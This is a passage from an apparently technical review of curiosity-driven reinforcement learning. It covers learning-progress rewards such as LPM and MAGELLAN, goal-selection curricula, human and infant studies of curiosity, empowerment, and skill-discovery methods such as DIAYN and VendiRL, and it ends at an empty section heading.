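Hou and colleagues return to the fall in prediction error in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and its error ε is the logarithm of the mean squared difference over all pixels. The error model g predicts the average log error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made in the same situation. The reward is the difference:

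r_int = g(o, a) − ε

Here o is the observation and a is the action. For static with a squared error of about 1, the error model learns to predict a log error of about 0. The actual log error is sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so the reward averages about zero. If the previous model had an error of 0.80 on the puzzle and the current one has 0.40, the reward is again 0.69.

Each step of the algorithm runs as follows:

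1. The agent acts, observes the result and computes the dynamics model's log error.
2. It saves the observation in a large memory and the error in a short queue, which holds about 100 entries in the tests. When the queue is full, the oldest error drops out.
3. It computes the reward, which is zero until the queue has filled for the first time.
4. It adds this reward to any task reward and updates its policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
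5. At fixed intervals, it trains the dynamics model on the memory and the error model on the queue.

The errors in the queue come from the dynamics model before its latest update, so the error model always describes the previous version, and the agent does not need to keep a copy of the old model.

### What the proof establishes

Hou and colleagues describe their reward as "a monotone indicator" of information gain. If the reward were monotone in the usual sense, more information would always mean more reward. What they prove is weaker:

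r_int ≥ IG / c

The constant c is positive and relates the likelihood of the data to the log error. They also show that, under certain conditions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

Rearranged, the bound puts a ceiling of c · r_int on the information gain. A small reward therefore guarantees that the agent learned little, but a large reward does not guarantee that it learned much. The reason is visible in the two quantities that the proof compares:

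c · r_int = log p(D | θ_D) − average of log p(D | θ) under the prior

IG = average of log p(D | θ) under the posterior − log p(D)

Here θ_D is the parameter setting that best fits the data. The first term of the reward is at least as large as the first term of the information gain, and the term the reward subtracts is no larger than the one the information gain subtracts. The differences between these corresponding terms have no upper bound.

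Two cases with c = 1, both satisfying the theorem's assumptions, show that an agent can receive a higher reward for a smaller information gain. In the first, the agent has two equally likely explanations, and the wrong one has 10,000 times the error of the right one. The reward is 4.6 and the information gain is 0.69, in units of natural logarithms. In the second, there are eight equally likely explanations, and each wrong one has 100 times the error of the right one. The reward is 4.0 and the information gain is 1.71.

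Hou and colleagues use a second theorem to argue that the error model is necessary. They claim that comparing the new model with a single earlier setting, instead of an average, could make the reward negative even when the agent has gained information. Their proof requires an earlier setting that fits the data better than θ_D. But they recommend choosing θ_D as the setting with the best possible fit, in which case no better setting exists and the argument about negative rewards fails. Averaging still has some value, because a single comparison can fall below the bound.

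The assumptions also fit a noisy TV poorly, because the analysis starts from independent Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, while a screen of static makes some places much noisier than others. Under that assumption, the log-likelihood depends on the squared error. Hou and colleagues use the logarithm of the error instead, which keeps the ranking of models but changes the distances between them. The theorem also averages over possible settings of the world model, while the error model used in practice averages over a short queue of past errors. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how well the theorems hold without the Gaussian assumption, and they rely on experiments for cases the theorems don't cover.

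### Tests with and without noise

In the simplest test, which used images of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Over five runs, LPM's reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, which subtracts a predicted variance from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different rewards until then. EDT, a bonus for observations far from those in the current episode's memory, kept giving more reward to the random transition.

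Hou and colleagues next used a 3D maze with three rooms, 2,176 reachable states and no task reward. They ran each method ten times in three versions of the maze. In the version without noise, EDT visited the most states (1,276). LPM visited the most when a wall in the middle room showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340).

LPM's average over the three versions was 1,348 states, about 7.6% more than the next method. These figures imply that it visited about 1,269 states without noise, slightly fewer than EDT. They also imply that it visited 13% more states with a flickering wall than without noise, a difference larger than its overall lead. The flicker should not affect a progress reward, so this difference may reflect chance or some other effect of the wall on training.

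In the Atari experiments, agents had two extra idle actions, which replaced the screen with a random photograph in the noisy versions. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, an episodic bonus, had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise but scored zero with it. The EME agent may have stayed idle to see new photographs and so never fired a shot, although a failure in training would give the same result. All three games give points often, so they test resistance to noise more than the search for rare rewards.

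In a small grid world where the agent had to cross lava to reach a goal, LPM did about as well as the older Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and both did much better than the other methods. LPM's clearest advantage is therefore in noisy settings.

The results are reasonable evidence that LPM resists these kinds of noise, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned competitor. Hou and colleagues trained all the agents themselves with the same image network, which keeps differences in architecture from affecting the result. In the maze, they also gave every intrinsic reward a weight of 1, but the rewards come in different units. A squared error might be 0.01 where a log reward is 0.69, so the same weight can be too small for one method and about right for another. The weight matters even without a task reward, because the training also includes a fixed bonus for keeping the policy random,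 which may outweigh a weak intrinsic reward. *Hyper*, a paper on this sensitivity, notes that curiosity methods need extensive tuning for each environment.

### Why progress remains hard to reward

Learning progress is often a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose the error in a region varies by about 0.3 from one observation to the next, and its average has fallen by 0.02. If the agent compares two separate averages of 25 errors each, their difference typically varies by about 0.085 by chance, which hides the improvement. Each average would need about 1,800 errors for the real change to be twice as large as the chance variation. The problem is worse if the agent always picks the region with the highest measured progress. Among ten regions of pure noise, that region would appear to be improving by about 0.13.

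Longer averages reduce this noise but delay the signal. The agent keeps getting reward after it has mastered something, and it notices a new opportunity to learn only after spending some time on it. Some skills also take long practice before predictions improve. Until then, an agent that follows progress alone cannot tell them from static and will move on to something else. The simulated robot with the toy got past this point only because it sometimes acted at random.

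With the logarithm, a fall in error from 0.000002 to 0.000001 gives the same reward, 0.69, as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40. An agent in a perfectly predictable corridor could therefore keep earning reward for improvements too small to matter.

What counts as progress also depends on how the designers measure error. The maze images are 160 by 120 pixels, so a key that covers 10 by 10 pixels makes up about half a percent of the picture. If error is summed over all pixels, an agent can earn far more reward for learning to predict the wallpaper than for learning what happens to the key.

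Even a perfect measure of progress would reward useless learning. An agent rewarded for progress could get stuck watching a television that showed an endless series of learnable puzzles, just as an agent rewarded for surprise gets stuck watching static.

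## Learning progress as a guide to which goals to practise

An agent can keep getting better at predicting an endless series of learnable puzzles by watching them, without having to solve any. Another family of methods measures progress in what the agent can do. The agent attempts goals, records how often it succeeds and practises most where its success rate is changing.

### Goals, success tests and a selector

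Agents that set their own goals are called "autotelic", a word that the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to the Greek for "self" and "end". According to *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), such an agent has a rule for picking goals, a policy that takes the goal as an input, and a reward function that depends on the goal. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) call the policy for a given goal a skill.

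At the keypad, the goals might be to light one lamp, two lamps and so on up to 20. Each practice episode then runs as follows:

1. A selector picks a goal g, such as lighting seven lamps.
2. The policy acts, with g as an extra input.
3. A test returns 1 if seven lamps are lit and 0 otherwise.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with this result.
5. The selector updates its estimate of the agent's competence, C(g), which is the probability that the current policy reaches g.

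The agent usually uses one network for all its goals, so practice at lighting six lamps can help it light seven. In most of these systems, the designers specify the possible goals and the tests, and the agent decides the order in which to practise. Researchers call this order an automatic curriculum.

### Absolute learning progress

Ideally, the selector would know how much k more episodes of practice on a goal would raise the agent's competence, C_{t+k}(g) − C_t(g). It can't observe the future, so most methods use the recent past instead:

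ALP_t(g) = |C_t(g) − C_{t−N}(g)|

This is absolute learning progress, the size of the change in competence over the last N episodes or updates. A common selector picks each goal with a probability proportional to it. Suppose an agent has four goals:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Absolute progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 20% | 45% | 0.25 | 54% |
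| C | 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 2% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 43% |

Goal D gets almost half of the practice because the agent is forgetting it. Forgetting is common when one network serves many goals, since an update that helps with B can damage what the network had learned about D. A selector that ignored losses would give 96% of practice to B and none to D, and competence at D could keep falling. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, describe the absolute value of learning progress as a correction for the gap between past and future progress. A recent fall in competence means that past progress is negative, but it suggests that renewed practice would help. This isn't certain, because competence also falls if the environment changes and the goal becomes impossible.

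Goal A gets no practice, although it might be about to become learnable. Most selectors therefore choose goals at random some of the time. If a fifth of the choices were random, A would get 5% of the practice and B's share would fall to about 48%.

### Forgetting and relearning

Using the absolute value of progress lets an agent produce the signal without improving overall, a loophole that signed progress closes. Suppose two goals interfere with each other. Practising the first raises its success rate from 40% to 90% and lowers the second's from 90% to 40%, and practising the second does the reverse. Each switch produces 0.5 of absolute progress on each goal, so ten switches produce a total of 10. The signed total is zero, and average competence stays at 65%.

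Whether this matters depends on what the signal trains. In the usual design, absolute progress only affects which goal comes next. The policy still receives its reward for success, so it has no incentive to fail. A selector that samples in proportion to progress would also give the two goals equal practice, which might end the cycle. But for a selector trained to maximise total absolute progress, alternating between the two goals would be a good strategy.

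### Estimating progress over many goals

An agent with four goals can test itself on each one from time to time, but testing thousands of goals takes longer than practising them, so researchers have looked for ways to share evidence between goals.

In 2013, Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer took the method of splitting a space into regions from Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity and applied it to goals, such as positions for a robot's hand. The agent draws more goals from the regions where its competence is changing most. ALP-GMM, which Rémy Portelas and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the regions with overlapping bell-shaped clusters. After each task, it finds the most similar earlier task and records the absolute difference between the two returns. It then fits the clusters to its recent records and draws more tasks from those with high average progress. Both methods need a space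 in which nearby goals are similar, and they work best when a few numbers describe each goal.

For separate tasks, which have no such distances between them, many researchers treat goal selection as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each task is a machine, and its payout is the agent's recent progress on it. Progress changes as the agent learns, so the selector must keep trying tasks on which the agent previously made none. CURIOUS, which Cédric Colas and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for groups of goals that the designers define. According to Lintunen and colleagues, the agent favours groups in which its success is rising or falling.

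Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, point out that methods using fixed groups of goals assume that practice in one group doesn't affect another, and can hide differences within a group. If success rates rise by 20 percentage points on half the goals in a group and fall by 20 on the other half, the group shows no progress. Retesting every goal avoids both problems but takes a lot of computation.

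### Progress compared with intermediate difficulty

A simpler rule is to practise goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. One version weights each goal by p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. This weight is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For the four goals above, the weights give shares of 8%, 43%, 7% and 42%, which are close to those from absolute progress.

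The rules give different results for a goal whose success rate stays at 50%, such as predicting a coin flip. If this were a fifth goal, the difficulty rule would give it 30% of the practice, more than any other. True progress on it is zero, but chance affects measured progress, as it does with prediction errors. Over two sets of 25 attempts, the success rates for the coin flip will differ by about 11 percentage points on average. The absolute value turns this difference into apparent progress more than half the size of goal D's real decline of 20 points.

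Difficulty is easier to measure than learning progress because it needs one success rate instead of a difference between two. It is also directly connected to how some language models learn. In the method described in *Manifold Bandits* (2026), the model answers each problem several times, and training compares the rewards for those answers. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also places the most useful practice near the limit of current competence. Its method, METIS, trains the language model itself to judge which problems are useful, so the judgement can change as the model improves.

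A related question is when to measure competence. Some agents adapt to a goal over a few attempts, so their first attempt understates what they can do. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) proposes an absolute progress score based on performance after adaptation, but leaves testing it to future work.

### A language model that predicts its own competence

Gaven and colleagues introduced MAGELLAN, a method that estimates an agent's learning progress on goals written in ordinary language. It trains a language model to predict the agent's success on any of these goals, instead of dividing them into groups.

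The agent itself is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, which learns to act through reinforcement learning. A second copy of the same model serves as the competence estimator. The two share their original weights, but each has its own set of small trainable additions, called adapters. The estimator works in five steps:

1. The estimator receives the goal and the starting scene as text. A small added network turns the model's internal representation of this text into a probability of success.
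2. After practice, the estimator trains on a record of the 5,000 most recent episodes, each marked 1 or 0. It draws recent episodes more often.
3. It saves a copy of its adapters and the added network at each update, and keeps the last 100 copies.
4. The estimated progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the predictions of the newest and oldest copies.
5. The selector samples goals in proportion to this difference. It also picks some goals at random, starting with all of them and falling to 20%.

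If the newest copy predicts a 45% chance of growing a carrot and the oldest predicts 20%, the estimated progress is 25 percentage points. Because training moves similar goals closer together in the model's representation, an attempt to grow a carrot also changes the prediction for growing a tomato. The estimator can therefore detect progress on goals that the agent has never practised.

### The Little-Zoo tests

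Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world with furniture, water, seeds and baby animals. The agent can pick up any object in the scene in two actions. It grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, which takes four actions. It can then feed the plant to a baby herbivore, for a total of seven actions, and feed the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore, for a total of ten. The agent may take up to about one and a half times the minimum number of actions.

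A goal combines an instruction with a scene, which gives about 19.5 million goals. Most are impossible, for reasons that are not always obvious. For example, "Grow lion" fails if the scene has no water, because the agent needs water to grow a plant, the plant to feed a herbivore, and the herbivore to feed the lion. In the sample of 25,000 goals for the main training runs, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. An agent choosing uniformly would practise growing carnivores in only about 500 of its 500,000 training episodes.

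The four baselines differ in whether they test the agent separately or rely on results from practice, and in whether they track single goals or groups of goals defined by an expert. The expert defined five groups, one for each of the four kinds of possible goal and one for all the impossible goals. The table gives the number of test episodes each method would need during 50,000 training episodes with 25,000 goals, if testing took place every 1,000 episodes.

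| Method | Basis of the estimate | Expert groups | Extra test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Tests of every goal | No | At least 1.25 million |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Tests of goals from each group | Yes | About 512,000 |
| Online-ALP | Past practice on the same goal | No | None |
| EK-Online-ALP | Past practice on the same group | Yes | None |
| MAGELLAN | Predictions learned from past practice | No | None |

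The first figure assumes one test per goal each time, and the second uses the experiment's setting of 2,048 tests per group. MAGELLAN needs no extra episodes, but it needs extra computation to train the estimator and score the goals. A full run of 500,000 episodes took 80 hours of GPU time with each method.

Gaven and colleagues first checked the accuracy of the estimates with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals. MAGELLAN's error was about the same as that of the methods with expert groups. This comparison is limited because the reference was EK-Eval-ALP's average for each group, and they averaged MAGELLAN's predictions over the same groups, so errors on individual goals could cancel out. They assumed that Eval-ALP had no error, since running it took too much computation.

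The training results are stronger evidence. Over eight runs each, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success on all four kinds of possible goal. Agents using Online-ALP never mastered carnivores. One likely reason is that Online-ALP keeps a separate record of up to 100 attempts for every goal, but 500,000 episodes spread over 25,000 goals average only 20 attempts each. EK-Online-ALP learned faster than MAGELLAN. When exploring, it chose a group at random, so it tried the impossible group one time in five. MAGELLAN's random choices landed on an impossible goal four times in five, using up at least 16% of its practice.

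Gaven and colleagues then compared predicted and actual success rates on goals that the agents had never practised. The average errors were:

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

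Online-ALP predicts zero success for any new goal, which was correct for carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow them. The other two methods overestimated how well the agent would do on new carnivore goals. EK-Online-ALP also had the advantage of being given each new goal's group.

In the last test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals with new ones at ten points in one training run, then continued training from each point with every method. When the agent was partway through learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as EK-Online-ALP. Later in training, agents using Online-ALP or uniform selection lost some of their skill after the change and didn't recover it within 50,000 episodes. At the one point where the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to carry over, and EK-Online-ALP found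 new learnable goals faster.

The estimator needed its own training. When Gaven and colleagues froze its language model and trained only the small added network, the agents got no further than growing plants. When acting and estimating shared one set of adapters, the agents got as far as herbivores. In the successful version, the estimator also learned to group impossible goals by the missing object, such as water, without labels for those groups.

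Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled world to open-ended learning in real settings. Little-Zoo also supplied the goals and an exact test of success. The experiments show that an agent can work out a good order in which to practise goals under those conditions, but they don't test whether it could invent worthwhile goals or judge its own success.

### When the fastest-improving goal is the wrong choice

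Even with perfect estimates, the goal with the most progress may not be the best one to practise. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions that together make it the best choice: all tasks matter equally, practice on one doesn't immediately affect performance on others, and practice doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. The last two rarely hold when one network learns related skills. Their own method keeps the progress estimate and adds a language model's judgement of what each task leads to:

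S(m) = h(LP(m)) · [w(m) + α·D(m)]

Here h turns past progress on task m into an estimate of future progress, w is the task's importance, D is its value for other tasks, and α sets how much D counts. Before training, the language model generates a graph in which each link has a strength between 0 and 1, showing how much learning one task should help with another. D adds up the importance of the unsolved tasks reachable from m, with less weight for weaker links and longer paths.

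Suppose progress is 0.10 on making a workbench and 0.15 on picking flowers, and both tasks have an importance of 1. Picking flowers leads to nothing further, but making a workbench leads to tools the agent hasn't mastered, so its D is 1. With α = 1 and a rescaling step left out, the workbench scores 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and the flowers score 0.15, whereas progress alone would have favoured the flowers.

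The method also uses the language model for tasks like goal A, on which the agent has made no progress. The model predicts which other skills would make direct practice on such a task likely to work, and the method checks whether the agent has those skills.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The gains were largest when the aim was to master a single goal, and the method made substantial progress on some goals where progress-based selection made little or none. When the aim was to improve on all 256 goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as single steps. The graph includes only helpful effects, so it can't be used to predict when practice on one task will harm performance on another. The method may also work less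 well in domains where the language model's knowledge is limited. *Manifold Bandits* also uses transfer between tasks, but infers it from the structure of a language model's internal representations.

### Do people follow learning progress?

People also have to choose what to practise, and experiments can test whether learning progress guides them. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 adults who played an online game about families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose one of four families and guessed which of two foods a monster liked. In three families, the answer depended on the monster's appearance, by rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 free choices. About half were told to learn as much as possible for a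 test, and the rest could play as they liked.

Ten and colleagues fitted each player's choices with models based on recent success rate, recent progress or both. They measured success rate over the player's last 15 turns with a family, and progress as the change in success rate between the first and second parts of that period. The model with both measures fitted best for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Adding familiarity to the model didn't remove the effect of either measure.

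This shows that progress affects choices in addition to the success rate, but it does not show that people generally seek progress. On a normalised scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in the first group and 0.08 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 in both. Many players must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid families they were improving on.

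Of the players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought a low success rate. The second group drifted towards the random family, as an agent rewarded for surprise would. But the researchers grouped players by their own choices, so better learners may have had more progress to follow. Instructions to learn had mixed effects. Players who expected a test had slightly higher final success rates, 79% compared with 76%, but used 37% of their turns on the random family, compared with 23% for the others.

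In a separate experiment, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), participants tended to stay with an activity while their prediction errors were falling and to leave when progress slowed. Their choice of the next activity depended on both its novelty and the progress they could expect. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, report that both factors also guided 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. Children who cared more about progress also learned better.

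### Progress before the first success

Someone trying combinations on a lock makes progress with every failure, because each one rules out a possibility. But their success rate stays at zero, so ordinary learning progress is zero too. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people use this kind of progress, which they call latent learning progress, to choose goals in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*.

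In their game, 175 university students chose which of six potions to make and then guessed the ingredients in order. Each potion had a single correct recipe, out of 12 possibilities for short recipes and 24 for long ones. There were 144 free choices and no payment for success. For an unsolved potion, the latent measure was

LLP = 1 − (recipes tried / possible recipes)

After six different failures with a short recipe, the measure is 0.5. Despite its name, it falls as the player gets closer to the recipe and reaches zero once the player finds it.

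Molinaro and colleagues compared five models, all of which included past performance. The model that added latent progress was the best fit for about 63% of players, a version that also included relationships between potions for 22%, and the model with ordinary progress for 12%. Most players preferred potions they had not yet mastered but were close to solving.

The result is good evidence that people use knowledge of the remaining possibilities, at least when there are few of them and feedback is reliable. It is weaker evidence about ordinary progress in general, because the experiment measured that progress by comparing prediction errors on successive attempts, which is noisier than averaging over many attempts, and no model included both kinds of progress. Choosing the same potion repeatedly also lowers its latent measure automatically, although the result held when the researchers allowed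 for a tendency to repeat choices.

Some designers use language models in place of human judgements about which goals are interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found in a controlled comparison that language models and humans choose goals differently, so a language model's preferences are not a safe substitute for human judgements.

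### What infants look at

Infants can't report what interests them, so researchers measure how long infants look at something. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found in *The Goldilocks Effect* that seven- and eight-month-old infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. This fits a preference for intermediate complexity, but a preference for learning could also explain it, since infants learn little from very simple or very complex events.

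In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) separated these possibilities by calculating each event's information gain, or how much it should change an infant's expectations. A shape appeared in the centre of a screen and then in one of four corners. In each sequence, it appeared in one particular corner 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. Before the first event, each corner has a probability of 25%. If the shape then appears in the top left and the probabilities change to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the event carries 2 bits of surprise but only about 0.08 bits of information gain. Information gain was the best predictor of how long the infants looked, while surprise and overall predictability had smaller effects.

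De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, followed up 60 infants who had done this task at eight months. In their analysis, looking time again rose with information gain (regression coefficient 66, standard error 21), while surprise had no clear effect (coefficient −18, standard error 20). But infants also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable, and this effect was almost as large as that of information gain.

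The same children took an intelligence test at three and a half. De Boer and colleagues had registered in advance a test for a straight-line relationship between IQ and sensitivity to information gain, and it found no link (p = 0.27). A more flexible curve showed a link (p = 0.006) and explained 22% of the variation in IQ. The association was mainly among the most sensitive third of infants. The researchers chose the curve before analysing the data, but the link needs replication because the sample was so small and most of the children came from well-educated families.

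The looking-time results are better evidence that learning progress, rather than surprise, guides infants' attention, but they concern what infants learn to predict, not which goals they choose to practise. Every sequence also had a pattern to learn, so the task could not show whether infants turn away from pure noise.

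## Rewards for control and for varied skills

An agent that chooses goals by learning progress still needs a set of goals and a way to test whether it has reached each one. Empowerment and skill discovery need neither. Empowerment rewards an agent for being in states where its actions have the most influence on what happens next, and skill discovery rewards it for developing behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

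### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the environment as a communication channel, in which the agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of actions and receives it as a later observation. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, or the largest number of bits it can carry:

E_n(s) = max I(A_1 … A_n ; S_n | s)

Here s is the current state, n is the number of actions, and S_n is the observation that follows them. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that observation. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the actions.

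Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and a move into a wall has no effect. Every outcome is certain, so its one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can be in next:

| Position | Possible next cells | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Sealed cell | 1 | 0 |

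An agent in the corner that chose its five actions equally often would stay put 60% of the time, and its next position would carry only 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it would have to end up in each of the three cells equally often. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do from a state, regardless of what it actually does there.

In a world without randomness, an agent that maximises empowerment goes where it can reach the most future states within n actions, as *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains. Randomness reduces empowerment, which is easier to see in another form of the mutual information:

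I = H(S_n | s) − H(S_n | A, s)

H stands for uncertainty in bits, and A for the sequence of actions. Suppose a television has eight channels and eight buttons. If every button picks a channel at random, the agent's empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If each button selects its own channel, it is 3 − 0 = 3 bits, more than on the open floor. An agent rewarded for empowerment has no reason to watch static, but it may keep changing channels indefinitely, because empowerment, unlike a novelty bonus, doesn't fade as the channels become familiar. Belikov compares this to people getting hooked on computer games.

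The agent must also be able to observe its influence, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) makes explicit. For example, if the agent can press a button that switches on a light in a room it never sees, the button adds nothing to its empowerment.

### Estimating empowerment

An agent that measures its control only one step ahead can miss it entirely. Suppose an agent twice picks one of two buttons at random and presses it, and a lamp lights only if the two presses were different. Neither press alone predicts the lamp, so an agent that scores each press separately, without remembering the other, measures 0 bits of control. Scoring the two presses together gives 1 bit, because the pair determines whether the lamp lights.

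As action sequences get longer, there are soon too many to list. On an open grid, ten actions make about 9.8 million sequences, but these lead to only 221 cells, which gives an empowerment of 7.8 bits. An exact calculation also needs the probability of every outcome. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* calls the channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute".

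A variational bound replaces the exact quantity with an estimate that is easier to compute and, on average, never too high. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to estimate the empowerment of action sequences without a world model. For single actions, Belikov derives a version that trains an inverse model q to guess which action led from state s to state s′. The reward is

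r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. If the agent on the grid chooses its actions equally often, each has a probability of 1/5. On the open floor, the next cell reveals the action, so q can reach 1 and the reward is log₂(5), or 2.32 bits. In the corner, three different actions leave the agent where it is. The best possible guess after staying put is therefore 1/3, which earns 0.74 bits, and the average reward is the same 1.37 bits as before. A worse inverse model gives a lower average, so the agent may overlook control that it has.

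When actions are continuous, a single one can carry infinitely many bits of information if the agent can choose any force and observe its effect with perfect precision. To keep this amount finite, Belikov suggests restricting the range of actions and adding noise.

### Discovering skills

The same bound works for whole behaviours if a label takes the place of the action. Karol Gregor and colleagues did this in 2016 with Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), and Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues in 2018 with Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN). In DIAYN, training goes as follows:

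1. The agent draws a label z, such as a number from 1 to 8, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy acts with z as an extra input. The policy for one label is a skill.
3. A second network, the discriminator, receives the state the agent has reached, but not the label. It estimates the probability q(z | s) that each label was in use.
4. The agent receives a reward of log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label.
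5. The discriminator trains on the true label, and the policy trains on the reward.

With eight equally likely labels, the agent receives 3 bits if the discriminator is certain of the right label, 2 bits if it gives that label a probability of 50%, and nothing if it gives it 1/8, which is no better than guessing. Below 1/8, the reward is negative. Both networks do better when different labels lead to different states. DIAYN also rewards randomness in the actions, to keep each skill as varied as possible while still distinguishable from the others.

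VIC's discriminator uses the first and last states of an episode, whereas DIAYN's uses states from throughout. VIC also learns how often to practise each skill, using the same reward. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) note in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* that VIC ends up practising only a handful of skills, which is why DIAYN chooses all skills equally often. Their method favours skills whose practice most improves the discriminator. In a test with 20 skills for a simulated running robot, it made the skills distinguishable earlier than DIAYN did, judging by plots made after 100 rounds of training, although DIAYN eventually did so too.

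### Distinguishable but trivial

The reward reaches its maximum once the discriminator can identify each skill with certainty. Eight skills that each move a robot one centimetre in a different direction can therefore earn 3 bits, the same as eight skills that move it across the room. Belikov describes an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and divides it into slices, one for each skill, without going far from the start. Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner, without taking the agent any farther.

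The problem grows as the discriminator observes more things. For example, a robot might stand still and wave its arms in eight patterns. Designers often prevent this by giving the discriminator only a few features, such as the robot's position. Lintunen (2025) points out in *VendiRL* that this requires them to know which features will matter for later tasks. A powerful discriminator can also memorise accidental differences between untrained skills, which training may then reinforce.

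DIAYN can be too strict as well. A robot might put a spoon in a mug by placing it there or by scooping it up with the mug, but both skills end in the same state, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart from that state. Belikov proposes a label with two parts. The discriminator would have to recover the first part from the early states and the second from the final state, so skills that share the second part would reach the same result in different ways.

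Other researchers replaced recognisability with distance. In 2022, Shuncheng He and colleagues counted skills as different if turning one into another takes a lot of work, and in 2024, Seohong Park and colleagues used distance in time. The one-centimetre skills would score poorly under these measures. In 2025, Seungeun Rho and colleagues used a language model to look for skills that differ in meaning.

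VendiRL leaves the definition to its user, who supplies a function that gives two identical skills a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity near 0. The method puts the similarities of all n skills into a table K, finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n and computes

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The Vendi Score is the effective number of different skills, and the agent receives it as a reward. For n skills, the score is 1 if they are all identical and n if they have nothing in common. Lintunen first used it to measure how much eight skills overlapped in a two-dimensional space. Eight random skills scored 2.646, and eight trained with a discriminator scored 7.617.

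The score is near-perfect because overlap was chosen as the measure. Another of Lintunen's functions sets the similarity to e^(−d), where d is the distance between the average positions of two skills. With this function, two skills 0.02 apart count as 1.06 skills and two skills 1 apart count as 1.87, even if a discriminator could separate both pairs perfectly. Training with it pushed the skills away from each other. A function based on direction spread them around the starting point, and one based on range made some skills cover more ground than others.

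None of these scores measures usefulness, which is usually tested by fine-tuning the skills on new tasks or training a controller that switches between them. Lintunen cites several successes with earlier methods but did not test VendiRL this way. There is also a theoretical reason for caution, because the best preparation for every possible task would typically require very many skills. If an agent learns only a few, someone has to decide which differences between them matter.

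### Rewards with complementary weaknesses

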